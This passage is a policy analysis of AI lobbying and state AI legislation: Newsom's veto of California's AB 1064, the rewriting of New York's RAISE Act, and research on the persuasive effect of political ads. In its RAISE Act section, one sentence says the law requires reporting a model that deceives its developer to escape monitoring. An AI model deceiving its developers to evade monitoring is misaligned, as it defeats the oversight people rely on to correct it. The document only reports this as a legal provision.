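A year later, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, the companion chatbot bill, for a reason much closer to what the industry had been saying. He wrote that the bill's restrictions were so broad that it "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI (California Legislature, *Governor's Veto*, 2025).

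| Source | Wording |
|---|---|
| TechNet ad | "our teachers won't be equipped to prepare students for the future" |
| American Innovators Network ad | the bill would block "the tools students and teachers need" |
| Trade groups' argument to legislators | the bill "effectively BANS access of anyone under 18 to general-purpose AI" |
| Newsom | the state can't get young people ready for a world full of AI by "preventing their use of these tools altogether" |

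Lima-Strong (2025) observed in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* that the veto message echoed criticism trade groups had made in ads, op-eds and letters. The word "unintentionally" makes Newsom's version more careful than the ads, and he didn't mention teachers or classrooms. His argument was closest to the trade groups' letters, which described how the bill's standard could lead companies to bar minors. This suggests that direct lobbying influenced the veto more than advertising did.

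Newsom ignored other arguments in the letters. In its veto request of 19 September, CCIA objected to the bill on free-speech grounds and warned that it could cost California between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in lost taxes. To get those figures, the association applied forecasts that AI would raise economic output by 1 to 15 percent to the state's $266 billion in tax revenue. It then assumed that California would miss out on nearly all the gains because most practical uses of AI would be "effectively banned". That assumption is absurd even as a worst case, because the bill placed no limits on adults. Newsom mentioned neither the budget nor the Constitution, but he did adopt the opponents' best argument, which was about an unintended ban.

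He could also point to an alternative he had just signed, State Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243. It requires chatbot companies to have procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Companies must also remind minors that they are talking to software, suggest breaks and keep sexually explicit material from them. CCIA and Chamber of Progress had come to accept SB 243 as a substitute for AB 1064, while TechNet and the American Innovators Network opposed both. Common Sense Media had withdrawn its support for SB 243 after late changes that it thought weakened the bill.

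Lima-Strong reports that Newsom's office was consulted on those changes. The governor's staff were therefore helping to shape the milder bill before the legislature had finished with the stricter one, and he may have preferred the milder bill long before the veto requests arrived. But the two bills didn't conflict, and their authors had hoped he would sign both.

Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". Known spending on ads against the bill was in the tens of thousands of dollars. Lobbying reports don't break down spending by bill, so nobody can check the group's figure.

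### How the RAISE Act was rewritten

New York's RAISE Act changed more after it passed than SB 1047 did before its final vote. News reports often blur the bill that legislators passed in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul's December draft and the law that resulted from their negotiations. The first and last columns here come from the texts themselves, and the middle one from reporters' accounts of a draft that Hochul never published:

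| | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's draft, December 2025 | Final law, signed March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | As in the draft |

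Lapowsky reports in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that the draft replaced the whole bill with the language of California's SB 53, almost word for word. Legislators then won some of it back, including the 72-hour deadline, and secured smaller changes in wording, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). For instance, the final law requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" risks, while the draft required it only to describe how it "approaches" them.

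The restored deadline is a limited victory because it applies to fewer incidents. The New York State Senate's June text would have required a company to report the theft of a frontier model's trained parameters within 72 hours if the theft was clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Under the final text, a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". One kind of incident still counts before anybody is hurt. A company must report a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

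In a few respects the final law goes further than the June bill. It counts a risk to more than 50 people as catastrophic, whereas the bill's threshold for critical harm was 100. It also creates an oversight office, funded by the large developers, that can write further rules. Those developers must register with the office before operating a frontier model in New York, and can face a fine of $1,000 a day if they don't.

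Some summaries of these changes contain errors or omissions. Route Fifty and IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* both place the new office in the "Department of Finance", but it belongs to the Department of Financial Services. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists three changes: the revenue test, the lower fines and the later starting date. It omits the removal of the release ban, which was arguably the biggest change. The legislature also dropped a duty to put "appropriate safeguards" in place against critical harm. The final law requires large developers to comply with safety frameworks that they write themselves.

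In the draft, Hochul removed the rule on distilled models, which was supposed to cover companies like the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek was probably never covered, because the June bill's $100 million spending test would still have applied and the company had reported spending less than $6 million on the final run of its best-known model. A source's complaint to Lapowsky that removing the rule had "let China off the hook" therefore went too far.

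### Why Hochul wanted the changes

The rewrite removed much of what the industry had opposed. Bloomberg Government, which saw the draft, reported in *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) that it would remove key provisions technology companies disliked. The remaining question is whether the advertising influenced these changes.

One person who had reviewed the draft told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." The source was anonymous and was guessing at Hochul's motives. Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, replied that "campaign donations have no impact on government decisions", but a spokesperson would say that whether or not it was true.

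According to Axios, Hochul sent her draft to the legislature on a Tuesday in December, the same week that Leading the Future's first ad against Assemblymember Alex Bores began. She can hardly have drawn up her position in response to that ad. But she could have been reacting to the super PAC itself, which had named Bores as a target in November, or to the AI Alliance's ads about jobs, which had been running for more than two weeks.

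Direct lobbying is at least as plausible an explanation. AI companies and startups had been urging Hochul to follow SB 53, and the American Innovators Network had spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year. But she seems to have gone further than some lobbyists asked. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC, the local industry association, had preferred parts of the RAISE Act to SB 53, and that the draft ignored those preferences. Hochul was also receiving money from the other side, as Bores had recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for her campaign.

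SB 53 would have appealed to a cautious governor even without lobbying. Another large state had already adopted it, the biggest developers were preparing to comply, and copying it addressed the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. The super PAC made the same complaint in its ad, accusing Bores of "creating a chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation".

Hochul also faced pressure from Washington. President Trump had announced that week that he would sign an executive order for a single national "rulebook" on AI, and the order he signed on 11 December directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Some people were suggesting SB 53 as the basis for a national standard, so a New York law that matched it might have seemed safer. In public, Hochul presented the final law as defiance of Washington, writing that the federal government, unlike her, didn't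 care about shielding people from AI's harms.

If SB 53 was the main influence, the 2024 campaign may have affected New York more than the 2025 ads did. Wiener wrote SB 53 as a milder successor to the bill that Newsom had vetoed. Wimbish reports that OpenAI and other companies then helped weaken it further, and Hochul used the result to replace a stricter bill in New York. The argument depends on how much the 2024 campaign contributed to Newsom's veto, which is uncertain.

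The sponsors had their own reasons to call the outcome a success. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), State Senator Andrew Gounardes announced a win "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". Bores told Route Fifty that they had shown SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". The final law is much closer to SB 53 than to the bill the sponsors had passed, though both statements are defensible.

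### How much political ads persuade

No published experiment seems to have tested the ads against these AI bills. Research on other political ads suggests that they usually change few minds.

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020) reports 59 experiments that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran with 34,000 people during and around the 2016 presidential campaign. Each week they randomly assigned people to watch real campaign ads or an unrelated commercial, then asked about the candidates. An ad moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and voting intentions by about 0.7 percentage points. Attack ads did no better than positive ones.

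In that survey, people had to watch the ads. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in a real campaign. Texas Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let the researchers randomize when and how heavily its television ads ran in different areas, as part of a $2 million advertising effort. They interviewed about 1,000 voters a day. Heavy advertising raised Perry's support by several points, but most of the effect disappeared within about a week.

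*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments, mostly on mail, phone calls and visits. Its best estimate of the average effect on voters' choice of candidate in a general election was zero. It did find effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. Bores's race was a primary, so ads were more likely to affect the vote, but this doesn't show that they decided the result.

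Most people also know little about any given bill, so a poll's description of it can strongly affect their answers. Gandhi told the members of Congress that 77 percent of likely California voters supported SB 1047. The figure came from a poll for the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm co-sponsored the bill, and the poll described the proposal as a requirement to test AI models for safety risks. The California Chamber of Commerce ran its own poll, in which 28 percent supported the bill and 46 percent opposed it. The Chamber had first told respondents that the bill could mean millions in fines for small startups that didn't follow orders from "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California.

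The 49-point gap is not a clean measure of the effect of wording, because the polls used different samples. A proper test would give two versions of a question to randomly chosen halves of the same sample. But the gap suggests that many people had no firm opinion and were responding to the description of the bill. The Chamber's question also repeated two of the campaign's claims, so its result is better evidence of how those claims affect people who hear nothing else than of support for the bill. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, ran a fairer poll that August, with questions it wrote with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill. More than 60 percent of respondents still supported the bill.

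### From voters to legislators

These studies measure how ads affect public opinion, but the public didn't vote on SB 1047 or the RAISE Act. An ad could persuade nobody and still influence a bill if a legislator believed it would persuade people, or took it as a warning that more ads would follow. It could also shift public opinion by several points without affecting a governor who had already decided.

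Two experiments on state legislators are more relevant to the question. For *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Bergan and Cole randomly chose which Michigan legislators would receive phone calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson surveyed New Mexico voters about a spending proposal and sent randomly selected legislators the results from their own districts. Those legislators became much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted.

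These results suggest that the form letters on Andreessen Horowitz's stopsb1047.com, or the 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices that Build American AI planned, could have mattered more than an ad seen by a million people. But anti-bullying rules had no wealthy opponents, and the Michigan legislators heard from real constituents with an opinion on one simple bill. On AI bills, legislators would have heard from both sides, often in identical letters that were easy to recognise as part of a campaign. SB 1047 passed both houses despite the letters against it.

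### Deterrence

Leading the Future's backers wanted other politicians to notice what happened to Bores, and some probably did. But no legislator appears to have said publicly that they dropped an AI safety bill because they feared the network.

Several events count against a strong deterrent effect. California enacted SB 53 a month after the network launched. Illinois legislators passed a frontier AI bill in 2026, although the network had said Illinois was one of the four states where it would start. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, despite heavy lobbying for the moratorium. That vote came before the network existed, so it shows the limits of the industry's influence in general, not of the super PACs' influence.

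There is better evidence that legislators have become more cautious about what they put in their bills. SB 53 had none of SB 1047's rules on reasonable care, shutdown or liability for catastrophes. After the veto of AB 1064, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and her colleagues replaced the "not foreseeably capable" standard with a duty to take "reasonable measures". In both cases legislators were responding to a veto, and a sensible legislator would try to meet the governor's objections even without an ad campaign.

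The super PACs became more cautious in the autumn of 2026. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the two AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future spent modestly on the general election, and most of that money went to safe seats. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public "despises the data center buildout".

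The retreat also has more ordinary explanations. Primaries usually decide who wins a safe seat, so a group that wants allies in Congress has good reason to spend early. The network supporting regulation held back too, even though the public's dislike of AI should have made it bolder. Leading the Future also had plenty of money left after the election for later races.
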